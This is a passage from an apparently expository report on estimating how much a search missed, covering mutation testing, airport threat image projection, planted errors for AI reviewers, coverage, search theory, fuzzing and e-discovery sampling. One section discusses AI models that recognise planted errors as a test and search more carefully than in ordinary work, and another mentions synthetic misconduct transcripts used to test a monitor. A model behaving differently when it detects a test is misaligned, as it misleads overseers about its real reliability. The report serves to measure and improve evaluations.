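Most mutants have no close counterpart among the real faults. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) used a stricter measure, which also considered how many tests failed and why. About half of 144 real faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only 10% of 32,002 mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. A score that counts all mutants equally therefore mostly reflects mutants that are not strongly coupled to any real fault. According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, 2025), it is also unclear whether the good results for ordinary software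 carry over to programs that train neural networks.

Coupling is a weaker condition than the seeding estimate needs. It means that a test that catches certain mutants will also catch the real fault. A set of tests could still catch 90% of all mutants but only 50% of the real faults, if most of the mutants were easy to catch.

How hard a planted bug is to find also depends on the search method. LAVA, a tool that plants bugs automatically, makes each one trigger only when part of the input equals a particular 32-bit number. Roy, Pandey and colleagues (2018) point out that this makes the bugs unusually hard for random testing to find, since each try would have about one chance in four billion of guessing the number. But a tool that analyses the program's branches can target that comparison directly. The same planted bugs would therefore make random testing look worse than it is, and could make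 branch analysis look better than it is.

The most direct comparison of planted and real errors for AI reviewers comes from chip design. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 language models whether pieces of hardware code met their specifications. For 42 designs, it had both a mutant and a real bug that an AI model had introduced while trying to write the code. The reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%), but missed the mutant in only 9 of 504 (1.8%). Using the mutants to estimate the number of misses on real bugs would therefore have given about 9, a third of the true number. Mahmud suggests the real bugs were harder to catch because a mutant changes one visible symbol, while an AI-written bug sits in code that a model wrote to look right.

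### Threat images in airport X-rays

Airports plant items on a much larger scale. In threat image projection, the X-ray system adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When the security screener presses a button to report a prohibited item, the system reveals whether it was projected. A screener's hit rate is the share of projected items they report. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set level.

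Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, checked these scores against tests with real objects. They had about 1.2 million responses to projected items from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored better on projected items also did better in the covert tests. The odds of finding the real object rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in the score.

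The scores were better at ranking screeners than at measuring recall. Screeners found 79% of the objects in the covert tests, which was lower than their hit rate on projected items. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% on projected items to find 90% of real threats.

Covert tests have a milder form of the same weakness, because somebody has to decide how well to hide the objects. The airport graded its tests for complexity. At its baseline settings, Buser and colleagues' statistical model predicts that a screener with an average score would find a gun in about 82% of the simplest tests, 61% of the middle group and 35% of the most complex. The overall figure of 79% therefore depends on the airport's mix of tests, and real smugglers may choose a harder mix.

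Projected items may be easier to find partly because some look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the item appeared to pass through another object or lie at an odd angle. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners rated 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

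We can work out how much this might matter. If a share u of the planted items is so artificial that the searcher always finds them, and its recall on the others is r, the measured recall is

u + (1 − u) × r

The airport's average hit rate was 88%. If screeners had found every unrealistic image, their hit rate on the realistic ones would have been (0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66, or about 82%. They would then have missed about 18% of the realistic images, not the 12% implied by the average.

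Screeners can also learn to recognize the planted images. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied used two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% of them every year. Hit rates rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise was real improvement and how much was familiarity with the images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, it became harder to tell them apart. The number of projected images needed per screener to reach the minimum standard of reliability for a rough comparison rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last.

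### Rare items are easier to miss

Planting also changes the search by making the items more common. In an experiment reported in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. A later study found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners. Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute the effect to a shift in how people respond, in which searchers who rarely find anything get into the habit of answering "nothing here".

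Airports project threats partly to counter this effect. The airport in the study by Buser and colleagues projected them onto 2.9% of bags, far more than the share that contains a real bomb. This probably makes screeners better at finding real threats, but the measured hit rate applies to screening with projection in use. If the airport tested its screeners for one month and then switched the system off, their recall would probably fall below the measured rate. One solution is to plant items at the same rate for as long as the search continues.

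Continuous planting has its own risk. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who only ever see projected threats may wrongly assume that a bag is safe when the system reports no projected item in it.

Rarity may affect language models differently. If a model reads each transcript in a new session, earlier transcripts can't make it expect to find nothing, though they might in a long session. Planting ten obvious bugs could also lower the number of real ones an agent reports if the agent tends to stop after a few finds, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in PROBE's single sessions.

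### Errors planted for language models to find

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested AI reviewers by inserting 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Each error contradicted something left unchanged elsewhere in the paper, so a careful reader could detect it. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers, either as text alone or with the figures. A review got credit for an error only if it identified where the error was and what was wrong.

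With an ordinary request for a review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. The rates varied widely by type.

| Type of planted error | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with figures | Pixtral, text only | Pixtral, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 28% | 17% | 67% | 71% |
| Number that contradicts the results | 1% | 3% | 36% | 20% |
| Trend stated the wrong way round | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

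One example of an invalid statistical claim is calling a method "significantly" better with a p-value of 0.08, when the usual limit is 0.05. A reviewer can see that mistake within a single sentence. The other two types require comparing separate parts of the paper, which may explain why the models did worse on them. Across all types, the models found fewer errors when they were given the figures, and they never reliably checked a visual claim against its figure.

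With differences this large, overall recall depends on which errors the researcher planted. Given only the text to read and 100 planted errors, Pixtral should find about 54 if 80 are invalid statistical claims and 20 are reversed trends. With 20 invalid statistical claims and 80 reversed trends, it should find about 13.

Pixtral also proposed the planted errors and judged whether each review had found them. This could have favoured errors that Pixtral notices easily, though 92% of a sample of its judgements matched a human check. Both models are older and open-weight, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would do.

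Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, ran a smaller test in autumn 2024. For a review of documents on health and town planning, they had recorded information from each document in a spreadsheet. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten of the documents with their entries and asked it to check the entries. It rated them accurate and suggested minor changes. The researchers then planted 39 errors and repeated the check, this time telling it to compare the entries carefully with the documents.

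The model found two errors, or 5%: one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four random passages of text. It missed all seven entries that gave the wrong type of policy objective. The researchers had also swapped the contents of some columns and rows, which put wrong information in 40 cells, and the model did not detect this. For some of the wrong entries, it cited a page where the information supposedly appeared.

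The 95% interval for 2 out of 39 is about 1% to 17%, and the true uncertainty is greater because many of the errors repeated one mistake. The test was still informative, because the model had also called the entries accurate before anyone planted errors in them, and without the test the researchers might have taken that verdict as evidence of a careful check.

### When the searcher recognises the test

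In Alharbi's study, adding one sentence that told the models to cross-check the paper's numbers and figures raised the detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%. A model that recognises a planted error as part of a test might respond as if it had received that instruction. Its score would then reflect a more careful search than it does in ordinary work.

This problem is worse than the one with artificial-looking threat images. When a gun looks artificial, the main effect is that it is easier to find. But a model that realizes it is being tested may search everything more carefully, including the parts with realistic planted errors. Removing the unrealistic errors from the score afterwards would not correct for that extra care.

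A model has many possible clues that an error was planted. The error may not match the style of the surrounding code, the project's history may show a recent unexplained change, or every file may contain exactly one error. To check for such clues, a team could mix planted errors with confirmed real ones and have people or a separate model try to tell them apart. If they do better than chance, the searcher may be able to as well. If they don't, that is only weak evidence that the searcher can't, because it may use clues they missed.

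### Errors that nobody thought to plant

Planted errors can only measure recall on kinds of error that somebody has thought of. Suppose a searcher finds all 299 planted errors, so that its recall on those kinds is at least 99%. If a share w of the real errors belongs to other kinds, on which its recall could be anything from 0 to 100%, its overall recall is somewhere between

0.99 × (1 − w) and 1

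For illustration, take w to be 17%, the share of real faults that Just and colleagues could not match to mutants. The test then guarantees an overall recall of only 82%. Planting more errors of the same kinds would raise that guarantee to at most 83%.

One response is to base the planted errors on past incidents, as when a team builds synthetic transcripts of misconduct to test a monitor. This makes the errors more realistic, but limits them to the kinds that somebody has noticed. Language models may help widen the range of planted errors. According to *Test vs Mutant* (2026), earlier research found that mutants written by language models often make the same tests fail as real vulnerabilities do. Mahmud's comparison suggests also collecting errors that code-writing models make by accident. Nobody has to imagine those in advance, although they may differ from human mistakes.

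Someone also has to check that the planted errors are real errors. Mahmud began with 120 pairs of correct and faulty code, and found that in six of them the "faulty" version worked correctly and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the reviewers appeared to have missed.

### Making the result more trustworthy

Someone other than the searcher should plant the errors, and the searcher should not know how many there are or where they are. It also helps to vary the number and to leave some batches without any. Airport screeners know that projected images are used to measure their performance, but a covert test can come without warning. Covert tests can also check hand searches and pat-downs, which projected images can't.

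The score also has to include false alarms, because a searcher that flags everything will find every planted error. In Mahmud's main test, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs but rejected 59% of the correct code. Checking the searcher's explanations also helps. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

Reporting results by type or difficulty can greatly change the estimate. Suppose 40 of the 50 planted errors in the first example were simple and 10 were subtle, and the 120 real errors found were also a mix of both.

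| | Planted | Planted errors found | Recall | Real errors found | Estimated real errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 40 | 38 | 95% | 90 | 5 |
| Subtle | 10 | 2 | 20% | 30 | 120 |
| Both, estimated together | 50 | 40 | 80% | 120 | 30 |

The combined estimate is 30 missed errors, but the separate estimates add up to 125. The combined figure is too low because subtle errors are more common among the real errors than among the planted ones. The Air Force report includes models that divide errors into categories of difficulty.

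Estimating each category separately requires more planted errors. With 2 found out of 10, the 95% interval for recall on subtle errors runs from about 2.5% to 56%, so the search could have missed between about 24 and 1,170 of them. A team would do better to plant most of its errors in the difficult categories, where recall is least certain, and make a separate estimate for each category.

The team can grade the difficulty of planted errors by how often other searchers miss them. Riz à Porta and colleagues did this for threat images, using a year of responses from the airport's screeners. Real errors are harder to grade because the team sees only those that somebody has found. If the searcher finds no real errors in a category, the formula gives zero as the number missed, however low the searcher's recall on planted errors. A searcher with 20% recall would find none of five real errors about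 a third of the time.

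## How much does coverage of the search space say about what was found?

Coverage measures where and how hard a searcher looked, whereas overlapping lists and planted errors measure a search by what it finds. Coverage is often easier to record, because a log shows which files an agent opened and a testing tool shows which lines of a program ran. But people use "coverage" for three different quantities.

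| | What it measures | What it bounds or estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Structural coverage | The share of the files, lines or transcripts that the searcher examined | Recall, which can't exceed the share of real items in the examined part |
| Search effort | The amount of effective looking, relative to the size of the search space | The chance of finding an item that is there |
| Statistical coverage | The share of the total chance of discovery that belongs to items already found | The chance that the next observation will be something new |

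### What the searcher never examined

A searcher can't find an item in material it never examined, except by a lucky guess. Structural coverage therefore puts a cap on recall:

recall ≤ share of the real items that lie in the examined material

An agent's recall, the share of flaws it finds, can be very different from the share of files it opens. Suppose a project has 1,000 files and 50 flaws, and 40 of the flaws are in the 100 files that handle network traffic. An agent that opens only the other 900 files has covered 90% of the project, but its recall can be at most 20%. If it opened only the 100 network files instead, it would cover 10% of the project and could reach a recall of up to 80%.

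The cap says nothing about how much the searcher missed in the material it did examine. Software testers have studied this question for decades, because they routinely measure what share of a program's lines or branches their tests run. (A branch is one of the routes a program can take at a decision, such as an "if".)

In the best-known study, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random sets of the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. The sets had fixed sizes, from 3 tests to 3,000. For each set, they measured coverage and the share of mutants that the tests caught. Sets with higher coverage generally caught more mutants, but larger sets both cover more code and catch more mutants. Among sets of the same size, the relationship was always weaker. For Joda Time, a date library, the rank correlation fell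 from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

Part of the remaining correlation between coverage and effectiveness arose because tests can only detect mutants in code they run. For test suites of a fixed size, Inozemtseva and Holmes found a moderate correlation when they counted all mutants, but a generally low one when they counted only mutants in code the tests had run.

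Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argue that fixing the size is misleading. Developers write tests to check particular behaviour, and the number of tests follows from that, rather than drawing a set number at random. Studies that record only whether a set of tests caught one particular fault also have a statistical problem. The correlation between a yes-or-no result and a normally distributed score can't exceed about 0.8, and the limit is lower if nearly every set catches the fault. In one case, 23 of the 6,068 available tests expose the fault, so a random tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of catching it. The highest possible correlation is then 0.56, so even a perfect relationship would look moderate. This problem doesn't affect the result for Joda Time, where the outcome was a percentage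 of mutants.

Chen and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 231 real faults. They built sets of tests one test at a time, adding a test only if it increased coverage. These sets were more likely to catch the fault than random sets of the same size. But when they cut a set that caught the fault down to a smaller one with full coverage, the smaller set often missed it. Coverage is therefore a useful guide to where to look next, but searches with the same coverage can have very different recall.

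### Running the faulty line and approving it

Language models now write many tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the earlier work on more than 100,000 such tests. Eleven models, two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, wrote tests for 318 Java methods that had each contained a real bug. A test counted as catching the bug if it passed on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one.

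Models whose tests covered more branches caught more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. Keeping only ten tests per method hardly changed the correlation. There were only 13 points, so the 95% interval is wide, about 0.59 to 0.96. Within a single model, the correlation between coverage and bugs caught was typically below 0.2. A team that always uses the same model therefore can't assume that higher coverage of some code means more of its bugs were caught.

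The models in those comparisons had seen the repaired code. When they saw the faulty code instead, coverage was a weak guide in every comparison. For example, one method was supposed to treat two pieces of text with the same characters as equal, even if the program stored them differently, but the faulty version treated them as unequal. A model that read this version assumed the behaviour was intended and wrote a test requiring the two to be unequal. The test passes, and because it runs the faulty line, the coverage report counts that line as tested. An auditor looking for existing bugs is always in this situation, because the code it reads may be wrong.

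Coverage also stops being informative when all the scores are close to 100%. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), line coverage was near its ceiling while the share of mutants caught varied widely, and the correlation between the two was only 0.11. Longer test suites tended to catch a smaller share of the mutants.

Coverage appears more informative for fuzzers, which are programs that feed other programs huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours at a time. As a fuzzer covered more code, it found more bugs, and the correlation was very strong. But even when two fuzzers differed clearly on both measures, the one that covered more code found fewer bugs on 10% to 15% of the programs.

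Bug counts may be part of the problem, since bugs are rare and the counts depend heavily on luck. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) split the test programs into random halves and used fuzzer rankings from one half to predict the ranking by bugs found in the other. Coverage rankings were better predictors than bug rankings on the 2022 data, and equally good on another collection of programs.

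Coverage is a reasonable way to choose between fuzzers, but it doesn't show how many bugs the chosen one has missed. Böhme and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a fuzzer found more than half of its bugs while branch coverage rose from 90% to 94%, so someone who stopped at 90% would have missed most of them.

### How hard the searcher looked

Structural coverage counts a file as examined whether the agent skimmed it or studied it. Search theory can account for the difference. The mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues developed it for the US Navy during the Second World War to plan searches for submarines, and rescue services later adopted it.

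An aircraft crew searching for a life raft will probably see it if they pass close by and probably miss it if they pass far away. Sweep width summarizes this as a single distance. Imagine an observer who sees every raft within a strip of a certain width and none outside it. If rafts are scattered evenly over the sea, the sweep width is the strip width at which this observer would see as many rafts as the real crew does.

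Write W for the sweep width, L for the distance flown and A for the area of sea. The effective area swept is W × L, and the search effort, which search planners also call coverage, is

C = W × L / A

If the aircraft wanders at random, we can divide its path into n short legs. Each leg sweeps an area of W × L / n, so its chance of finding the raft is C/n. The chance that every leg misses is

(1 − C/n)ⁿ

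which approaches e^(−C) as the legs get shorter. Therefore

probability of detection = 1 − e^(−C)

When C = 1, the crew has searched enough to sweep the whole area once, but a random path gives only a 63% chance of finding the raft because it crosses some places several times and others never. The chance rises to 86% at C = 2, 95% at C = 3 and 99% at C = 4.6. The perfect observer flying parallel tracks would be certain to find the raft at C = 1. Real searches usually fall between these two cases, so planners can use the random-search formula as a cautious estimate if they have the right sweep width.

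For an agent reading documents, the closest equivalent of sweep width is the chance that one reading reveals an item that is in the document. If this chance is d, and the agent makes N readings of a collection of D documents, then

C = d × N / D

Suppose each defect sits in one file and each reading of that file finds it with probability d = 0.832, the rate at which Smyth and colleagues' agents reported defects they had fully read. An agent that reads every file once will find 83% of the defects. An agent that makes the same number of readings but picks files at random, sometimes rereading one, will find 1 − e^(−0.832), or about 56%. Keeping a list of unread files would raise the second agent's recall by nearly half with no extra reading.

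Sweep width depends on the object as well as the searcher. A crew will see an orange raft from further away than a grey one. Similarly, d will be lower for subtle items, and it may vary with the length of the document and the model's reasoning effort. A team can measure d by planting items, but it should measure d separately for each kind. Suppose 1,000 transcripts contain equal numbers of blatant and subtle incidents, with d at 0.9 for blatant ones and 0.1 for subtle ones. An agent makes 2,000 random readings. If we use the average d of 0.5, C = 1 and the formula gives a recall of 63%. If we calculate recall separately for each kind, it is 83% for the blatant incidents and 18% for the subtle ones, which averages 51%.

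The formula also assumes that each look has an independent chance of finding a flaw. If a model misunderstands a line of code the same way each time, rereading it increases C but not the chance of finding the flaw. The overlap between repeated runs of the same model suggests this happens often.

Rescue planners add one more factor, the chance that the missing person is in the search area at all:

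probability of success = probability that the person is in the area × probability of detection

If there is a 70% chance that a lost hiker is in a particular valley, a search of the valley with C = 2 has about a 60% chance of success. Searching the same valley for longer cannot raise the chance of success above 70%.

### The chance that the next find is new

Statistical coverage needs only a record of what the searcher found and how many times each item was found, whereas search theory requires an estimate of sweep width. The main tool is the Good-Turing estimate, used earlier in the example of workers looking for duplicate records. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reports that Alan Turing developed it while breaking the Enigma codes during the Second World War, and that his colleague I. J. Good later described it.

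Suppose a searcher makes n observations, with repeats, and sees f₁ of the items exactly once. Set aside one of the observations and ask whether it would have been new to someone who had only the others. It would have been new only if its item appears nowhere else, which is true of f₁ of the n observations. So the estimated chance that the next observation will be new is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

The algebra leads to the same place. If each observation has a chance pᵢ of being item i, the expected missing mass after n observations is the sum over all items of

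pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

because item i must be missing from all n. The expected number of items seen exactly once, divided by n, is the sum of

pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The sums are almost identical. The second is slightly larger, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

A searcher who has made 200 observations and seen 8 items exactly once has a missing mass of about 4%. This doesn't show how many items are left. There could be one with a 4% chance of turning up next, or 400 with a 0.01% chance each.

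In fuzzing, each generated input is an observation, and *STADS* treats the things that inputs do, such as running a particular branch, as species that an ecologist might discover. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next input will do something new. If a crash would count as a new species, the chance that the next input causes one can't be higher than the chance that it does something new, so the estimate is useful even when the fuzzer has found no bugs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses it as an upper bound on the remaining risk, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* does the same for a campaign that has found no vulnerabilities.

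Suppose a fuzzer has tried 10 million inputs, and 50 of the species have each appeared only once. The chance that the next input will do something new is about 1 in 200,000. That chance applies to each input, so an attacker's fuzzer could still find something new by trying millions more.

The estimate assumes that the chances stay the same throughout the search. Many fuzzers adapt by building new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so their chance of finding a particular error rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). They warn that an engineer who stops once the estimate falls below the acceptable risk might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach that risk. An AI agent that uses what it has just read to choose which file to open next is also adapting, so the same caution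 probably applies.

The estimate can also be too high, and *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) addresses this problem. Suppose one input in 10,000 enters a rarely used function with 40 branches. All 40 branches count as seen once, so the estimate is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. But only one input did anything unusual, so 1/10,000 is a better estimate.

### From a fuzzer's inputs to a user's risk

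A missing mass always refers to a particular way of sampling. For a fuzzer, it is the chance that the next generated input will do something new, which may have little to do with what users experience. In July 2026, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, proposed applying the same formula to reports from beta testers. If n is the number of reports and s is the number of defects reported exactly once, s/n bounds the chance that a user will meet a defect that no tester has met. The bound doesn't require knowing how many defects there are, and it gives a defect on the sign-in screen more weight than one in an obscure menu.

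The bound holds only on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated software with 20 equally common defects. After 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true figure was 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of the simulations. A developer who has only one set of reports and wants a reliable upper bound needs to add a margin to the estimate.

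The denominator also has to count what the claim is about, whether that is reports or testers. Suppose 1,000 testers file 100 reports, and ten defects appear in only one report each. The chance that the next report describes a new defect is about 10%, but the chance that the next tester files such a report is about 1%. The reports must include repeats, because a bug tracker that merges duplicates lists every defect once, which would make s/n equal to 100%.

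Developers need new reports after they repair a defect that kept users from reaching part of the program. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare such a defect to a closed door that hides any defects behind it. They reason that the estimate already allows for the hidden defects, because those can't affect more users than the door does. This is true as long as the first defect remains unrepaired. Suppose 300 of 1,000 testers report that the payment page crashes. That defect is well known and adds nothing to s. Once the developers repair it, users reach the pages behind it for the first time, and the old reports contain no information about those pages.

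### When the new finds dry up

A discovery curve shows the total number of different items found as the search goes on. It usually rises steeply and then flattens. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule for stopping at that point, for example when the fuzzer covers fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. Such a rule is a sensible way to avoid wasting computing time, but it doesn't show that the search is complete.

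The reason is that an item the method has no chance of finding has a pᵢ of zero in the sums above, so it adds nothing to the missing mass. A program could contain a thousand such flaws, and the curve would still flatten and the Good-Turing estimate would still fall towards zero. We saw this in the search for drugs in development, where the simpler versions of Bioptic Agent levelled off while the full version was still finding more.

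Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM (2026) show the problem in detail in *The History Is the Detector*. They built BUGSTONE-E2E, which turns past security repairs into 1,033 rules for finding similar flaws. Each rule names function calls that can be dangerous, such as one that runs a command on the computer. Ordinary software lists every place in a program that matches a rule, and a filter removes those that look safe. A language model then judges the rest.

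To see how much the results vary, the researchers ran the system ten times on an old version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images. The rules matched 30,594 places, the filter removed 21,584 of them, and merging duplicates left 8,115 candidates. GPT-5 mini judged the same candidates in every run.

Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, but the findings differed from run to run. Together the ten runs reported 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in all ten and 55 in only one. Nearly all the variation came from the model changing its verdict on the same code. On average, the second run added 32 new findings, the third added 18, and the tenth added only five or six.

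The ten runs made 1,343 reports in total, counting repeats. The Good-Turing estimate is

55 / 1,343 ≈ 4.1%

so about 96% of the reports in an eleventh run should be repeats. A version of Chao's estimator puts the number of findings that the system could eventually report at about 302, of which the ten runs had found 80%. The two figures differ because the remaining findings are ones that the model rarely reports. They could be 20% of the total and still make up only 4% of the next run. (The researchers didn't confirm these findings by running the code, so false alarms may have inflated both estimates of what remains.)

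Pillow's developers have since disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities in that version. Only five were among the 8,115 candidates. The rules missed 14, eight of them because no rule covered that type of flaw, and the filter removed the other two. Together, the ten runs found four of the five that reached the model, and a typical run found one.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the model judged in each run | At least 99.7% |
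| Reports in the next run that should be repeats | 96% |
| Findings so far, as a share of all that the system could report | 80% |
| Known vulnerabilities that reached the model | 24% (5 of 21) |
| Known vulnerabilities found in ten runs | 19% (4 of 21) |
| Known vulnerabilities found in a typical run | 5% (1 of 21) |

The first three rows describe how thoroughly the system searched its own list of candidates, and they look reassuring. The last three rows depend on what the list left out. Wu and colleagues point out that 302 is not an estimate of the number of vulnerabilities in Pillow.

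The rescue planners' formula fits these results well, though five vulnerabilities are too few to test it properly. If a run finds one in five of the vulnerabilities within its reach, ten runs amount to C = 2, and the formula predicts that they will find 86% of the five reachable vulnerabilities, or 4.3. The ten runs found four. More runs could raise recall from 19% to 24% at most, because the other 16 vulnerabilities were outside the area that the model searched.

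Using a stronger model wouldn't have changed this. The researchers also gave the candidates to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-5.6 luna, and the ten runs of GPT-5 mini had already reported 97% to 99% of what each one found. Because all the models started from the same candidates, the overlap between their lists doesn't show that the search was nearly complete.

When a discovery curve flattens, a better test is to change the method and see whether new items appear. Wu and colleagues did something like this on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL, which contained 64 vulnerabilities that its developers later disclosed. Their system, BUGSTONE-E2E, found 33 of them with GPT-5 mini. They counted a vulnerability as found if a report named the right function, so some of these may be wrong diagnoses. Giving the same candidates to a different model, Kimi K2.5, added only two. Three other security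 tools, which select which code to examine, added eight more, although each found fewer vulnerabilities in total than BUGSTONE-E2E. These tools also used larger models, so the change of method may not explain all of the difference.

That still left 21 vulnerabilities that no tool found. Four are in a header file and in hand-written assembly code, which none of the tools can parse, so rerunning the tools would not find them.

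## How large a sample of the rejected material is needed?

A person can read the wolfSSL files that the tools couldn't parse. A random sample of everything a search passed over will include such files in proportion to their number, along with documents that no search term matched and transcripts that no monitor flagged. Scaling up the number of real items in the sample gives an estimate of how many the search missed, without any assumption about the searchers. This method requires a judge who can recognise what the searchers missed, and a lot of reading if real items are rare.

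Checking the accepted items puts no useful upper limit on the number missed, as the example of the 1,000 submitted papers showed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no method valid in all cases can do better without looking at the rejected material.

### From elusion to recall

Elusion is the share of the rejected material that is in fact real. If a search found F real items and rejected D items, and the elusion is e, then it missed e × D real items, and

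recall = F / (F + e × D)

*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from the e-discovery association ACEDS, gives an example in which a review finds about 4,000 relevant documents and discards 100,000. A sample of 1,078 discarded documents contains three relevant ones, an elusion of 0.28%. At that rate, the review missed about 280 relevant documents and its recall was about 93%. The 95% interval for elusion is 0.06% to 0.81%, which corresponds to between 60 and 810 missed documents and recall between 83% and 99%. If the review had found only 400 relevant documents, the same sample would give a recall range of 33% to 87%.

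The number found may be an estimate too, if nobody has checked all the accepted items. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through a case in which a filter accepts 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. The team samples 300 of the rejected sentences and finds none that are relevant, so at most 853 relevant sentences were missed. It also samples 500 of the accepted sentences and finds 100 relevant, so the filter caught at least 4,983. Each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, so both hold with at least 95%, and recall is at least

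4,983 / (4,983 + 853) ≈ 85%

Finding even one relevant sentence among the 300 would have lowered the guaranteed recall to 79%, and two would have lowered it to 75%.

### How the method reached the courts

In 2013, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana had to decide whether Biomet, a maker of hip implants, had searched its files well enough. Biomet had handed over 2.5 million documents, and the plaintiffs thought the number should be closer to 10 million (*In re Biomet M2a Magnum Hip Implant Products Liability Litigation*, 2013). The court approved the search. As the law firm Morgan Lewis (2013) pointed out, the court relied on measurements of precision, which can't show how many relevant documents are missing.

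Five years later, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois set out a much better test in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken* describes the procedure. The party handing over documents mixes together 500 that its reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software excluded from review. An expert on the case then judges all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from.

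The first two groups are there because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose reviewers marked 100,000 documents relevant and 100,000 irrelevant, and 800,000 went unread.

| Pile | Size | Sampled | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 100,000 | 500 | 400 | 80,000 |
| Marked irrelevant | 100,000 | 500 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Unread | 800,000 | 2,000 | 25 | 10,000 |

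Recall is 80,000 out of 100,000, or 80%. A team that sampled only the unread pile and trusted its reviewers would have overstated recall as 100,000 / 110,000, or 91%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns against this shortcut for the same reason.

A 2023 court order called elusion testing standard practice. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a patent case, Deal Genius reran a set of search terms over its email and handed over 54 documents. It then sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents left over and found two relevant ones, an elusion of 0.08%. The special master, whom the court had appointed to settle document disputes, applied that rate to a later count of 662,502 and estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained. Because this estimate rests on only two finds, its 95% interval runs from about 70 to 2,000.

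O2COOL then asked for one more search term, which turned up 28 documents, all of them relevant. None of the 28 had been in the sample. A random sample of that size would miss all of them about nine times in ten, so their absence is no reason to distrust it, although the special master thought it a bad sign. He was right, though, that the low rate didn't settle the matter, since it already implied that hundreds of relevant documents remained, and a well-chosen search term finds them with far less reading than a random search. He ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another term as well.

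According to the order, parties sometimes agree in advance to stop if elusion is below a benchmark such as 2%. In a pile of 662,502 documents, a 2% benchmark would allow more than 13,000 relevant documents to be missed.

### When the sample contains nothing

Many samples of rejected material contain no real items at all. This doesn't mean that there are none, but it does limit how many there can be. If a share p of the rejected items is real, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

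(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. We used the same calculation to find that showing a recall of 99% takes 299 planted errors with no misses.

Now suppose a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and rejects 10 million. A team reads 3,000 of the rejected documents, which is weeks of work, and none is relevant. By the rule of three, elusion is at most 0.1%. But 0.1% of 10 million is 10,000, so recall could be as low as

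1,000 / (1,000 + 10,000) ≈ 9%

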